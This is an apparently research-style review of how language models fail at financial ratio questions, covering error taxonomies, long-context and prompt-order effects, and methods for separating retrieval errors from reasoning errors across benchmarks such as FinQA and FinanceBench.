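Formula errors rose from 1 of 20 failures to 14 of 40, which is unlikely to be chance even with samples this small. Extraction errors stayed low throughout, with seven in total.

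Calculation errors make up a smaller share of failures as problems get harder, although Tang and colleagues write at one point that these errors increase and at another that they stay about the same. Multiplying each share by the failure rate in the last row gives the errors per problem. Calculation errors affected about 4.9% of easy problems, 4.1% of medium ones and 5.5% of hard ones, which is roughly flat given the sample sizes, while formula errors rose from 0.5% to 3.1% to 5.1%. Calculation's share of failures fell because DeepSeek-R1 made more formula errors, not because it calculated better on hard problems.

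### Why the counts disagree

In all three analyses, the researchers prompted the models to write programs for a computer to run and accepted only answers within 0.2% of the reference, so neither choice can explain the gap between 5 calculation errors in 100 and 32 in 100. The strict limit probably raises the number of calculation errors in each analysis. For example, the option price above was off by 0.37%, so a limit of 1% would have accepted it.

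The material is the most obvious difference. A FinanceReasoning problem states the few numbers it needs, so there is little to misread. A FinMMDocR question takes an average of 5.3 steps to extract figures and 5.7 to calculate with them, and about two thirds of the questions need more than one page. The model had the whole document, so most of its "document understanding" errors would count as selection errors here, though some look more like a failed search within the prompt. In one of these errors, o4-mini-high used accounts receivable of 954 instead of 467, so it forecast 1,048 instead of 509. In another, it used equity of 3,057 instead of the reference figure of 3,152, apparently because it took only the parent company's share. This changed the answer from 0.022 to 0.023, which was enough to make it wrong.

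FinMMR lies in between. The models it tested had to read images, but someone had already picked out most of the relevant ones. Adding unneeded images from the same report lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, another image-reading model, by 8 to 12 points.

How a study defines its error types matters about as much as the material it tests. FinanceReasoning counts mistakes in unit conversion, percentage format, significant digits and sign as calculation errors. Nandula counts a wrong unit as a misreading. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark built on SEC filings, has separate labels for precision, units and the wrong period, but groups wrong formulas and wrong arithmetic under "computation logic". The same wrong unit could therefore be a calculation error in one study, a selection error in another and a separate category in a third.

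This also helps explain how a model that writes programs can make so many calculation errors. A computer will divide correctly, but it won't convert the answer to a percentage unless the program includes that step. The model may also have done some of the arithmetic in text rather than in the program. The published examples from DeepSeek-R1 are worked out in prose, and Tang and colleagues noticed in FinMMR that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned at length in text before writing any code.

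The labels are not fully reliable either. FinMMDocR's only published example of a calculation error is about the change in a company's cash conversion cycle, the number of days between paying suppliers and collecting from customers. The model answered −1.63 days. The reference program calculates 1.63, then replaces it with 7.42, with a comment that it is following an instruction to do so. The model got at most the sign wrong, and the recorded answer is plainly wrong. In another example, the question specifies hundreds of millions of yuan, and the model's answer of 29 is in that unit, but the reference answer of 2,890 is in millions. Doubtful reference answers in two of the ten published examples are a good reason not to read much into small differences between the counts. They don't show that a fifth of the sample is bad, since the published examples may not be typical.

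The three analyses also used different models, and each tested only one, so the effect of the model can't be separated from the effects of the other differences between the analyses.

### Which step fails when

FinMMDocR compares accuracy on questions with few steps and questions with many, which gives some evidence that does not depend on the labels. In these runs, the models received text that software had extracted from the pages.

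| Model | Up to 4 figures to extract | 5 or more | Up to 4 calculation steps | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.8% | 50.6% | 54.1% | 53.7% |
| o4-mini-high | 49.5% | 46.2% | 47.6% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 29.0% | 14.7% | 28.9% | 14.6% |

For the two stronger models, extra calculation steps made almost no difference to accuracy, while extra figures lowered it by 3 to 6 points. GPT-4o lost half its accuracy with either increase. Questions with more figures usually need more calculation as well, so its results don't show which of the two was responsible. When o4-mini-high worked from page images instead of text, it lost about 12 points with either increase, so the cause is unclear there too.

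When a capable model has to pick several figures out of a long document, selection is the step most likely to fail. Each figure carries a small risk of error, and these risks multiply, which reduces accuracy more at this step than at any other. Small models make selection errors even with only three pages to read, mostly by getting the units or columns wrong.

When the prompt already lays out the facts, a strong model seldom picks the wrong one. Most of its remaining errors involve formulas or precision, and the share involving formulas grows as the problems get harder. *FinChain* compared six models on 200 questions and found a similar pattern. The stronger models mainly made arithmetic errors and misapplied formulas, while the weaker ones also invented steps and gave answers in the wrong format. *BizFinBench.v2* (2026) examined 500 errors from each of several newer models on real business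 questions. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3, the largest shares came from combining several variables and from high-precision computation. Because these are shares of each model's errors, a model could show this pattern and still make few errors of any kind.

Arithmetic slips are probably the main problem only when a model works through many steps without running a program and the grading is strict. In a question like the one about Activision, which gives the formula and needs only two simple operations, the main risk is taking a figure from the wrong column or line. If the question leaves out the formula, the choice between average and year-end equipment is at least as likely to decide whether the answer is right.

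## Does longer text harm the calculation when no evidence is missing?

Calculating a ratio usually requires figures from more than one passage. This makes the prompt longer, adds figures that a model could mistake for the right ones, and requires the model to combine figures from separate places. Any of these could cause a wrong answer even when the prompt contains all the evidence. Most experiments that test these effects separately use school mathematics or general knowledge instead of filings, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong with a ratio than of how often it does.

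### Filler with nothing in it

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of length. ("Retrieval" in their title means finding facts inside the prompt, not the search that selects what goes into it.) They took short problems and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the evidence and the question. Three of their tasks are standard tests: GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). In the fourth, the model is given the values of 50 variables and must add three of them, which is quite similar to adding three figures from a page of accounts.

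The filler was essays in one version and blank spaces in another. In a third version the researchers masked the filler, so that the model could not draw on it at all. The model then had exactly the same information as in the short problem, and only the distance between evidence and question had grown. Two small open models still did much worse:

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, no filler | 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral-7B, no filler | 30,000 masked tokens |
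|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add three of 50 variables | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| GSM8K | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| MMLU | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| HumanEval | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Distance isn't the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell when blank spaces came before the evidence and the question followed it directly.

To check whether the models could still find the evidence, Du and colleagues asked them to recite it word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, the same number as without filler, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24%. The reciting and the solving were separate runs, so even when the model could recite every number in a problem, it may not have used them all correctly when solving it.

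Larger models did far better. With 30,000 blank spaces in the prompt, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still got every sum of three variables right. On GSM8K, GPT-4o lost 7 points and Gemini gained 6. The one large drop was in Claude's MMLU score, which fell from 82% to about 15%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so Claude was probably failing to answer in the required form rather than reasoning badly. Length alone therefore badly hurt small models at picking out three numbers and adding them, but it did not affect two strong 2024 models, at least up to 30,000 tokens. The filings behind FinanceBench's public questions are about four times that length.

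### Models that check less

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, react differently to long prompts. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five of them on 400 olympiad mathematics problems, once with the problems alone and once with each problem placed after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays.

| Model | Correct, problem alone | Correct, after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare |
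|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

With the plays in the prompt, the models reasoned for less time, and most of what they dropped was checking. The plays did not confuse them, and they mentioned the plays briefly, if at all. On easier problems, Qwen3-32B used 12% fewer tokens than usual to reach its first candidate answer and 36% fewer after it. The researchers also removed the last 64 tokens of finished reasoning and let the model continue. It stopped within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with the problem alone, and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of filler in front. *Reasoning on Multiple Needles In A Haystack* (2025) had already linked longer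 prompts to shorter reasoning in questions that join two facts.

In a closer look at 30 of the olympiad problems, accuracy fell mostly on the medium and hard ones. A fixed asset turnover ratio is easier to calculate, which suggests that irrelevant text should reduce a reasoning model's accuracy only slightly there. But it may lead to more column errors. In Nandula's tests, letting models reason at length reduced the number of wrong figures they took from the right pages, and a model that checks less in a long filing may lose some of that benefit. We can't tell from this experiment whether it does, because the irrelevant text was Shakespeare, which contains no revenue figures that a model could confuse with the right ones.

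### Other pages from the same document

*Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) comes closer to what someone reading a filing faces. It uses 847 answerable questions about documents that average 48 pages. Financial reports account for about a tenth of the full question set and have no separate scores. The model always received every page labelled as containing evidence, and the researchers added up to 18 other pages from the same document, starting with those a search system ranked most relevant.

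Adding 18 unneeded pages to the needed ones lowered accuracy from 54.4% to 43.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 46.1% to 31.4% for Gemma-3-12B. About half of each loss came with the first three added pages, roughly 4,000 tokens. Removing a needed page did more harm than adding the 18 unneeded ones. On questions that needed several pages, removing one cut Qwen's accuracy from 39.2% to between 16% and 19%.

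The researchers also repeated the test with the pages that the search ranked as least relevant. This is the nearest thing to a comparison between extra text and competing text:

| Three pages added for Qwen3-VL-8B | Accuracy | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | | |
| Most relevant | 48.4% | 13.3% | 7.0% |
| Least relevant | 49.4% | 9.5% | 4.2% |

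The net loss in accuracy is nearly the same whether or not the added pages resemble the question, so most of it seems to come from simply having more pages. Similar pages changed more answers, though, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right, so some of them evidently helped. A page that resembles the question is also a weaker distractor than last year's balance sheet, which has the same headings and line items but different numbers.

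On a second set of documents, adding three pages lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 68.5% on questions with one source of evidence, and from 66.2% to 61.4% on questions with several. The smaller drop on questions with several sources suggests that extra pages don't widen the gap between lookups and ratios, which draw on several passages. In *VELD-QA* (2026), another set of questions about long documents, the gap between descriptive and analytical table questions likewise changes little when models see all pages instead of only those with the evidence.

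### Question first or filing first

In FinanceBench, prompt order had the largest effect when the evidence was held fixed. When Islam and colleagues put the whole filing before the question, GPT-4-Turbo answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 25% when they put the question first. Claude2 fell from 76% to 37% with the same change. Given only the pages containing the evidence, GPT-4-Turbo did slightly better with the question first, 89% against 85%, but this is a difference of about six questions and could easily be chance.

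Islam and colleagues suspected that the models lost track of the question after thousands of tokens of evidence. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, give another explanation. In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The model therefore processes a question at the start of the prompt before it has seen any evidence, and it can combine the two only when it begins to answer.

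In a test of 21 small models on multiple-choice questions about short texts, accuracy was 69% when the text came before the question and 55% when it came after, about as low as with no text at all. Models in which every token can draw on every other showed no gap. The models that did show one could recite the answer options equally well in both orders, so forgetting was not the cause. But the texts were a few hundred words at most, and models may still forget a question after 100,000 tokens. The gap also grew with length, from 6 or 7 points on the shortest texts to between 21 and 25 on texts about three to four times as long, which is consistent with the difference between results on whole filings and on gold pages.

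The order of question and text probably matters less now. Asking a Gemini model to reason step by step reduced the gap between the two orders from 11.8 points to 2.0, because the reasoning comes after both the question and the text and can draw on both. The better order also varies by model. In *Ref-Long* (2025), a test of how well models trace references in long documents, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 did better with the question last and the 70-billion version with the question first. Still, a score can drop by more than 50 points with no change in evidence, formula or arithmetic, so some answers labelled "reasoning errors" may be ones that a different prompt would have prevented.

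### FinQA questions in full filings

*DocFinQA* (Reddy, Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues, 2024) builds on FinQA, a set of financial calculation questions that each come with a short passage. It pairs 7,437 of those questions with the original filings instead of the short passages, which increases the average text per question from under 700 words to about 123,000.

GPT-3.5 answered about 67% of questions correctly when given the original passage and about 40% when it had to rely on a search of the filing. The model never received a long document in this test, so the 27-point drop does not show that longer text harms the calculation. The search supplied one or three pieces of about 500 tokens each, and the best search system had the right piece among its top three only 55% of the time.

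By a rough calculation, missing evidence is enough to account for the whole drop in GPT-3.5's score. The search found the right piece for 55% of questions. If GPT-3.5 had answered 67% of those correctly and none of the others, it would have scored 37% (0.55 × 67%), and it actually scored about 40%. The exact share of the drop caused by missing evidence can't be calculated, because the "right piece" is only the one that best matches the original passage. Filings repeat their main figures, so other pieces must sometimes have held the answer. With a single retrieved piece, GPT-3.5 scored 39% although the search had found the right one only 35% of the time.

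Reddy and colleagues tested long reading on 200 questions about filings of at least 100,000 tokens. GPT-4 scored 47.5% with search. It scored 23% when it went through the filing in sections of 100,000 tokens, extracted what seemed relevant and answered from the extracts, and 20% when it revised a draft answer section by section. In FinanceBench, by contrast, GPT-4-Turbo did much better with the whole filing than with a search of it. The two studies used different questions, and Islam and colleagues put the filing in the prompt instead of having the model work through it in sections. GPT-4-Turbo answered ten fewer of their 150 questions correctly with the whole filing than with only the gold pages. This drop is a fair estimate of the combined effect of length and competing figures on a strong 2023 model when the question came last in the prompt, though it includes any harm from cutting off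 the longest filings.

Two later studies of filings also do not separate the effect of longer text from that of missing evidence. In *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025), six models answered 432 numerical questions about company reports. They gave a correct and properly supported answer 47.2% of the time when given passages from a keyword search, and 99.5% of the time when given only the facts they needed. However, the keyword search may have missed some of those facts. *DEEPCHART* (2026) tests whether models can extract and calculate the data for a chart. Adding a little text around the financial tables made hardly any difference, but using full 10-Ks clearly reduced performance on both extraction and calculation. That test had only 50 cases, and some filings may have been too long for the models to process in full.

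### Right parts, wrong whole

Even in a short prompt, a model may know each part of an answer and fail to put them together. Press and colleagues named this the compositionality gap in 2022, after finding it in the GPT-3 models. It is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose parts it gets right:

gap = (all parts right, whole wrong) / (all parts right)

Their questions joined two facts from memory, much like asking for the birth year of a book's author, where the model must recall the author and then the year. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) repeated the measurement on newer models with four two-step tasks, one of them pure arithmetic (add 100, then double). The gap was 49% for GPT-4o but 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of about the same generation. For DeepSeek, it was 41% without reasoning and 31% with it, with a limit of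 2,000 reasoning tokens. Size also helped, with diminishing returns. Among Llama 3 models, the gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, with no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion.

Reasoning probably helps because the model can write down the intermediate result and then use it. A model that answers at once must hold that result internally, and it often stops halfway. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models that recalled nearly every individual fact but correctly combined only 11 or 12 of 20 pairs of facts. When asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, they typically went wrong by answering "Denmark". The equivalent for Activision would be to answer 267.5, the average equipment value, without dividing. Reasoning doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1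 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced some chains of reasoning that were only partly correct, even when they took the right number of steps.

A ratio is easier to join than these chains in one respect, because the equipment can be looked up without knowing the revenue, and a question that includes the formula names every part. To measure the gap for Activision's fixed asset turnover, a tester would ask separately for revenue in 2019, equipment at the end of 2018 and equipment at the end of 2019, then give the model all three figures and ask for the ratio, and finally ask the original question. Suppose a model gets every part right for 80 companies out of 100, and the whole ratio right for 72 of those 80. Its gap is the other 8 out of 80, or 10%.

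That 10% could mean less than it seems to, because models don't always give the same answer twice. The invented model from earlier completes the ratio 86% of the time. If its errors are random on each attempt, it will fail 14% of ratios even just after getting every part right, so it would show a 14% gap without any special difficulty in combining the parts. Asking for the parts several times would show how much of a measured gap comes from this randomness.

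### An experiment on ratios

No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to add competing figures from other years while keeping the needed evidence the same, then compare how well models look up figures with how well they calculate ratios. Tang and colleagues came closest in FinMMR, where they added unneeded images from the same report, but they didn't compare this with adding neutral material of the same length.

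Work on other subjects shows why a test of length needs to hold other factors constant. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on logic problems in which more steps also meant more text, and in a statistical model, length accounted for nearly all the harm. When the researchers kept the text equally long at every number of steps, length and the number of steps mattered to a comparable degree. *Mixing Matters* (2026) is a good template because it moves only the document with the answer and keeps the question, the other documents and the total length the same.

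For filings, the same questions could go through five conditions, always with the question last:

| Condition | What the model receives | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | The needed statements | Baseline |
| Neutral | 20,000 tokens of prose without figures, then the statements | Length |
| Competing | 20,000 tokens of other years' statements, then the needed ones | Competing figures, compared with Neutral |
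| Split | The neutral prose placed between the needed statements | Distance, compared with Neutral |
| No evidence | The other years' statements alone | Recall from training, and guessing |

The distance between facts is worth testing separately because the evidence on it conflicts. *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025) found that the gap between two relevant documents matters more than their order, at least for models without special training. But the test with two facts 500 tokens apart found no effect from the pair's position in the prompt.

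The added statements must not repeat the needed figures. For Activision's 2019 ratio, that rules out the 2018 and 2020 filings but allows those for 2017 and earlier. The cause of a wrong ratio would then often be clear. For example, a ratio calculated with 2016 revenue would point to the added pages, the only place that figure appears. In every condition, the model would be asked for each of the three figures separately as well as for the ratio. If extra text lowers accuracy on the ratio only as much as the errors on the separate figures predict, then it makes the figures harder to read but doesn't affect how the model combines them.

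The test would need far more than 50 questions. When pages were added for Qwen3-VL-8B, 13% of its answers became wrong and 7% became right. If answers change about as often in this test, the margin of error on the change in accuracy would be about 5 percentage points with 300 questions and about 3 with 1,000.

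## How can retrieval errors be told apart from reasoning errors?

To find out why a ratio is wrong, a tester has to save what reached the model, then change it and see whether the answer changes. A full test has four parts:

1. Run the whole system and save the exact text of each prompt.
2. Check, question by question, whether that text contained everything the answer needs.
3. Put the same questions to the same model with only the gold evidence in the prompt.
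4. Put them again with the figures supplied, then with the formula as well, then with a calculator too.

Many studies do only part of this, and the part they choose affects how many failures they blame on the search.

### Two counts of the same failures

Suppose a system answers 100 questions about ratios and gets 50 right, and the same model gets 88 right with gold evidence. The simplest calculation compares the two scores:

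retrieval errors = 88 − 50 = 38

reasoning errors = 100 − 88 = 12

The saved prompts allow a different count. Suppose the evidence was complete for 60 questions, of which the model got 45 right, and incomplete for 40, of which it got 5 right. The system's accuracy then breaks down like this:

accuracy = P(complete) × accuracy when complete + P(incomplete) × accuracy when incomplete

= 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.125 = 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50

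Of the 50 failures, 35 happened when evidence was missing from the prompt and are now counted as retrieval errors, down from 38. The other 15 happened with all the evidence in the prompt and are counted as reasoning errors, up from 12.

The table shows one way in which both sets of numbers could arise.

| Full system | Questions | Right with gold evidence | Wrong with gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
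| Evidence complete, answer right | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Evidence complete, answer wrong | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Evidence incomplete, answer right | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Evidence incomplete, answer wrong | 35 | 31 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 88 | 12 |

For 7 questions, the model had all the evidence but answered correctly only after the surplus passages were removed. Comparing scores classifies these as retrieval errors because cleaner evidence fixed them, but they are reasoning errors because no evidence was missing. For 4 other questions, evidence was missing, but the model would have failed even with it. Comparing scores classifies these as reasoning errors, while checking the prompts classifies them as retrieval errors. These two groups explain the difference between the counts: 35 + 7 − 4 = 38.

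Gold evidence is unusually short and clean, so comparing results on retrieved passages with results on gold evidence tends to count errors caused by clutter as retrieval errors, along with those caused by missing pages. Some researchers classify clutter errors this way on purpose. *Fin-RATE* has separate labels for needed evidence that ranks far down among the retrieved passages and for needed evidence that is outnumbered by misleading passages, and it groups both under retrieval.

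We can use the same numbers to estimate roughly how much a better search would help. If it found all the evidence but returned just as much surplus text, the model would get about 75 of the 100 questions right, which is its present rate when the evidence is complete. Reaching 88 would also require removing the surplus. This estimate assumes that the questions with missing evidence are no harder than the rest, but they often are, because the search is more likely to miss a passage when a question needs more of them.

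Ghawate (2026), in *FinRCA-Bench*, checked the evidence in this way on synthetic accounting records. The model had to say why a payment did not match the bank's records, choosing among 15 causes or "no failure", and each case had a hidden list of the evidence needed to establish the cause. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 318 of 439 cases right with a search that followed links between records. Leaving out 11 technical failures, the published counts imply these results:

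| | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient evidence | 64 | 15 | 81% |
| Insufficient evidence | 254 | 95 | 73% |

Ghawate concludes that retrieval failures outnumbered reasoning failures by 95 to 15. But the model did almost as well without sufficient evidence as with it. If full evidence had raised accuracy to 81% in the cases that lacked it, only about 29 more answers would have been right, so most of the 95 would probably have been wrong anyway. Even the 29 is uncertain, because the 8-point gap in accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 points. Retrieval still mattered a great deal. With a plain similarity search that found less than 1% of the needed records, the same model got only 9 cases right and replied in 428 that the evidence was insufficient.

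Evidently, partial evidence was often enough to choose the right label. Calculating a ratio requires both figures, so accuracy with incomplete evidence should be close to zero. If it isn't, the model is probably answering from memory or using evidence that the annotators did not mark.

### Finding one passage or all of them

A search's complete recall is the share of questions for which it finds all the evidence needed. Many studies report other kinds of recall, which can be much higher. *CrossModalQA* (2026), a test of search across text and images, reports any-hit and average recall, while *QueryFlow* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports average and complete recall. The last column of the table assumes that a question needs three passages and that the search finds each one independently with probability 0.8.

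| Measure | Score for one question | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Any-hit recall | 1 if the search finds at least one needed passage, otherwise 0 | 1 − 0.2³ = 99% |
| Average recall | Needed passages found, divided by needed passages | 80% |
| Complete recall | 1 if the search finds every needed passage, otherwise 0 | 0.8³ = 51% |

Ratios can be harder than lookups even for a model that never miscalculates, because the figures they need may be on different pages. If a search had an independent 80% chance of finding each page, it would find the one page needed for the Amcor receivables question 80% of the time, but both pages needed for Activision's turnover only 64% of the time.

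Real searches don't find passages independently. A search that finds an average of 80% of three needed passages would find all three 80% of the time if it always found all or none, but only 40% of the time if it never missed more than one. Average recall therefore doesn't show how often a search finds everything it needs. In Ghawate's test, the search that followed links found 78% of the needed records on average, but found all of them in only 36% of cases.

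The choice of measure can change which system looks better. Huang and colleagues tested search systems on MuSiQue, a set of general-knowledge questions that join two to four facts. An older system, HippoRAG 2, had higher average recall than their own QueryFlow (64% against 62%), but it had lower complete recall, meaning it found the full set of needed documents for fewer questions (31% against 38%). Across four question sets, QueryFlow's lead over another system, GFM-RAG, in complete recall grew with the number of documents a question needed, from 6 points for two documents to 18 points for four (50% against 32%).

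Returning more documents also helps retrieval. QueryFlow's complete recall rose from 70% with ten documents to 78% with thirty, but the model then has more to read, and unneeded text also causes errors.

Complete recall is a coarse score. *More Context, Same Budget* (2026) points out that a search that finds all but one of the needed passages scores the same as one that finds none, and that passages other than the annotated ones may also suffice. Testers should therefore report average recall as well.

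### Gold facts in FinQA

Researchers were comparing a system's own search with gold evidence before today's chatbots existed. For *FINQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021), eleven finance professionals wrote 8,281 questions about pages from companies' earnings reports. For each question, they marked the sentences or table rows needed to answer it and wrote a short program that calculates the answer. In the system that Chen and colleagues built, one model ranked the sentences and rows on the page and passed the top three to a second model, which used them to write a program for a computer to run.

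| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| System with its own search | 61.2% |
| System with gold facts | 70.0% |
| Finance experts | 91.2% |
| Crowd workers without expertise | 50.7% |

Supplying the gold facts cut the failure rate from 38.8% to 30.0%, so by this comparison retrieval caused about 23% of the failures. Chen and colleagues also read 50 of the errors and attributed 15% of them to retrieval. The margin of error for a sample this small is about 10 points, so the two estimates are consistent. Half of the remaining errors came from missing financial knowledge. Most of the others were numerical, such as mistakes in multi-step programs, in unit conversions or in matching numbers to years.

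The search caused only a small share of the errors, partly because its task was easy. It only had to pick rows and sentences from a single page, and its top three results included about 90% of the needed facts. A system that searches hundreds of filings has many more chances to miss something.

The model trailed the experts mostly because of reasoning errors. Even when given only the facts it needed, it scored 21 points lower than experts who worked from the whole page. The system's accuracy also fell from 68% on one-step programs to 23% on programs with three or more steps, but those figures come from the version that did its own search, so they reflect both missing facts and incorrect programs.

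### Narrowing the search in stages

A search can choose the wrong filing or the wrong page of the right one, and a single comparison with gold evidence doesn't distinguish these errors. Kobeissi and Langlais separated them in their February 2026 tests of Qwen-2.5-7B by searching all the filings behind FinanceBench's public questions, then only the right filing, then only the gold pages.

Kobeissi and Langlais presented revised answer scores in May 2026 in *Measuring and Closing the Retrieval Gap in Financial Question Answering*. The same scores appeared that summer in a French conference paper, *Évaluer la récupération dans les systèmes RAG pour la question-réponse financière*. In the table, page recall is averaged over all 150 questions, and the answer scores cover the 50 metrics-generated ones.

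| Where the search looks | Page recall | Numeric match, February | Numeric match, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| All filings | 34% | – | 24% |
| The right filing | 60% | 26% | 44% |
| The gold pages | 100% | 34% | 70% |

The revision changes the conclusion. The February scores made reasoning look like the main problem, because giving the model the right pages instead of just the right filing fixed only 4 of the 50 answers. On the revised scores, the same step fixed 13 and left 15 wrong, so Qwen's failure rate with the right pages is 30% rather than two thirds. Page recall is identical in all versions, so the change must come from how the model answered or how the researchers scored its answers. The revised scores are probably more reliable, since two later publications agree on them.

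With the revised scores, the 38 failures of the full search divide fairly evenly into three groups. Restricting the search to the right filing removed 10, restricting it to the right pages removed another 13, and 15 remained.

Some of those last 15 may not be reasoning errors. Even in the gold-page run, the model received only the five best-matching pieces, which could leave out a needed line. This was probably rare. The collection has 12,013 pages and 15,171 pieces, or about 1.3 a page, so five pieces would usually cover one or two pages in full.

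Other systems can outscore an ordinary search restricted to the right filing, so its score is not an upper limit. Kobeissi and Langlais trained a model to rank whole pages before choosing pieces from them. It searched all the filings and reached 50% numeric match on the revised scores, against 44% for the restricted search.

Pages for metrics-generated questions were also comparatively easy to find. With the search restricted to the right filing, page recall was 68% on these questions and about 56% on the other two types. The gap was wider for the trained page-ranker, at 81% against about 42%. Kobeissi and Langlais attribute this to filings printing their financial statements in predictable places. Hard-to-find pages alone therefore can't explain a low score on metrics-generated questions.

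The errors could still come from failing to find all the pages a question needs. If every metric question needed two pages, an average recall of 68% could mean that the search found both pages for anywhere from 36% to 68% of the questions. Publishing that share, known as complete recall, would give the exact figure.

### Questions that make sense on their own

A question can test retrieval only if it identifies what the search should find. The FinQA question "What was the net change in tax positions in 2014?" has one answer when it is presented with the page it refers to, but in a collection of thousands of filings the answer depends on the company. If a search returned another company's tax note, the test would record a retrieval error even though the note fits the question as worded.

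This problem affects most questions that researchers wrote for a specific passage. For *T2-RAGBench*, Strich, Isgorur and colleagues had financial experts check samples from FinQA and two similar sets, and only 11.8% of the questions had a single correct answer without their passage. A language model then rewrote 23,088 questions to include details such as the company's name and the year, which raised the share to 93%. When Llama 3.3 70B received the right document, its accuracy on the old and new wordings differed by less than 0.1 points on average. The rewriting therefore made the questions searchable without noticeably changing how hard the calculations were.

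The rewritten questions show a large retrieval gap. Each document in this collection is an extract of about 900 tokens from a report, and the search returned three of these extracts.

| What Llama 3.3 70B received | Right document in the top three | Correct number |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | – | 5.1% |
| Summaries of the documents found | 46.4% | 22.2% |
| The same search, with full documents | 46.3% | 39.5% |
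| Full documents from the best search method | 49.4% | 40.9% |
| The right document | 100% | 72.7% |

The second and third rows show why a tester should check the text that reached the model instead of the list of search results. The search found the right document equally often in both, but accuracy was 17 points lower with the summaries, which left out figures that the calculations needed. A tester who measured only document recall would mistake the extra failures for reasoning errors, even though the model never received those figures.

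With the best search method, the model also scored slightly higher than the method's recall suggests. If the model got 72.7% of questions right when the search found the right document, those questions would account for 36 of its 41 points. The other 5 would have to come from the half of the questions for which the search failed, at a success rate of about 10%, twice the model's rate from memory alone. Some of those questions may have been answerable from another document. The search may also have done best on the easier questions.

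Strich and colleagues then examined 1,583 of the errors that models made when given the right document. Most were arithmetic mistakes, misread tables or unnecessary reasoning. But about 11% were caused by faults in the test, not by the models' reasoning. About 6% came from faulty rewriting of the questions, which usually confused an amount with a percentage, and about 5% came from original questions that were unclear.

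### Evidence that nobody marked

Gold labels usually list only one location for each figure, although later filings often repeat it. If a search finds Activision's 2019 revenue in the 2020 filing, the model has the right number, but a check against the gold pages will mark the evidence as incomplete.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Sufficient Context* by judging the retrieved text itself. They call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. The rater needs only the question and the text, not the recorded answer or a list of gold pages. Gemini 1.5 Pro's ratings matched human labels on 93% of 115 general-knowledge examples.

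Their results also show that passages can be labelled gold or supplied with a question and still lack the information needed to answer it. MuSiQue provides passages with every question, but the rater found them insufficient for 55% of the sampled questions.

Leading models of 2024 also gave correct answers 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues think knowledge from training explains most of this. In other cases the model filled one gap in a chain of facts, guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question, or benefited from a rating mistake. Guessing helps much less with a ratio to two decimal places, but memory can still help with well-known companies. Running the model without documents gives a rough measure of how much memory helps. Changing a figure in the supplied statement is a more direct test. If the answer still matches the original figure, the model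 relied on memory.

A rater that is right 93% of the time still distorts the counts. Suppose it judged the 100 invented questions and called about 60 of the prompts sufficient. In the study, 6.5% of the prompts it called sufficient were not, so at that rate about 4 of the 60 would lack evidence. Most answers without full evidence are wrong, so those 4 would add 3 or 4 errors wrongly counted as reasoning errors. The rater would also wrongly reject about 4 complete prompts, which would leave about one real reasoning error out of the count. The count of reasoning errors would go from 15 to about 17 or 18.

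Financial questions could be harder to rate than that. A rater judging whether a prompt is sufficient for a turnover ratio has to know that the ratio needs equipment figures from two dates. A rater that uses only the year-end figure will accept a prompt without the other one, and a model that makes the same mistake will then appear to have failed despite having complete evidence. For calculated answers, a safer method is to list the needed figures in advance and have a program look for each one. For Activision, it would look for 6,489, 282 and 253 along with their line names and dates, since a number like 253 could also appear in the report as an unrelated figure.

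### Finding the step that fails

Once the evidence is known to be complete, the tester can supply the parts of the calculation in turn. In the invented example, the model still got 12 questions wrong with gold pages. Suppose further runs on the same 100 questions went like this:

| What the model receives | Right answers | What the improvement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Gold pages | 88 | |
| The needed figures, with their line names, dates and units | 94 | 6 selection errors |
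| The figures and the formula | 98 | 4 formula errors |
| The figures, the formula and a calculator | 100 | 2 calculation errors |

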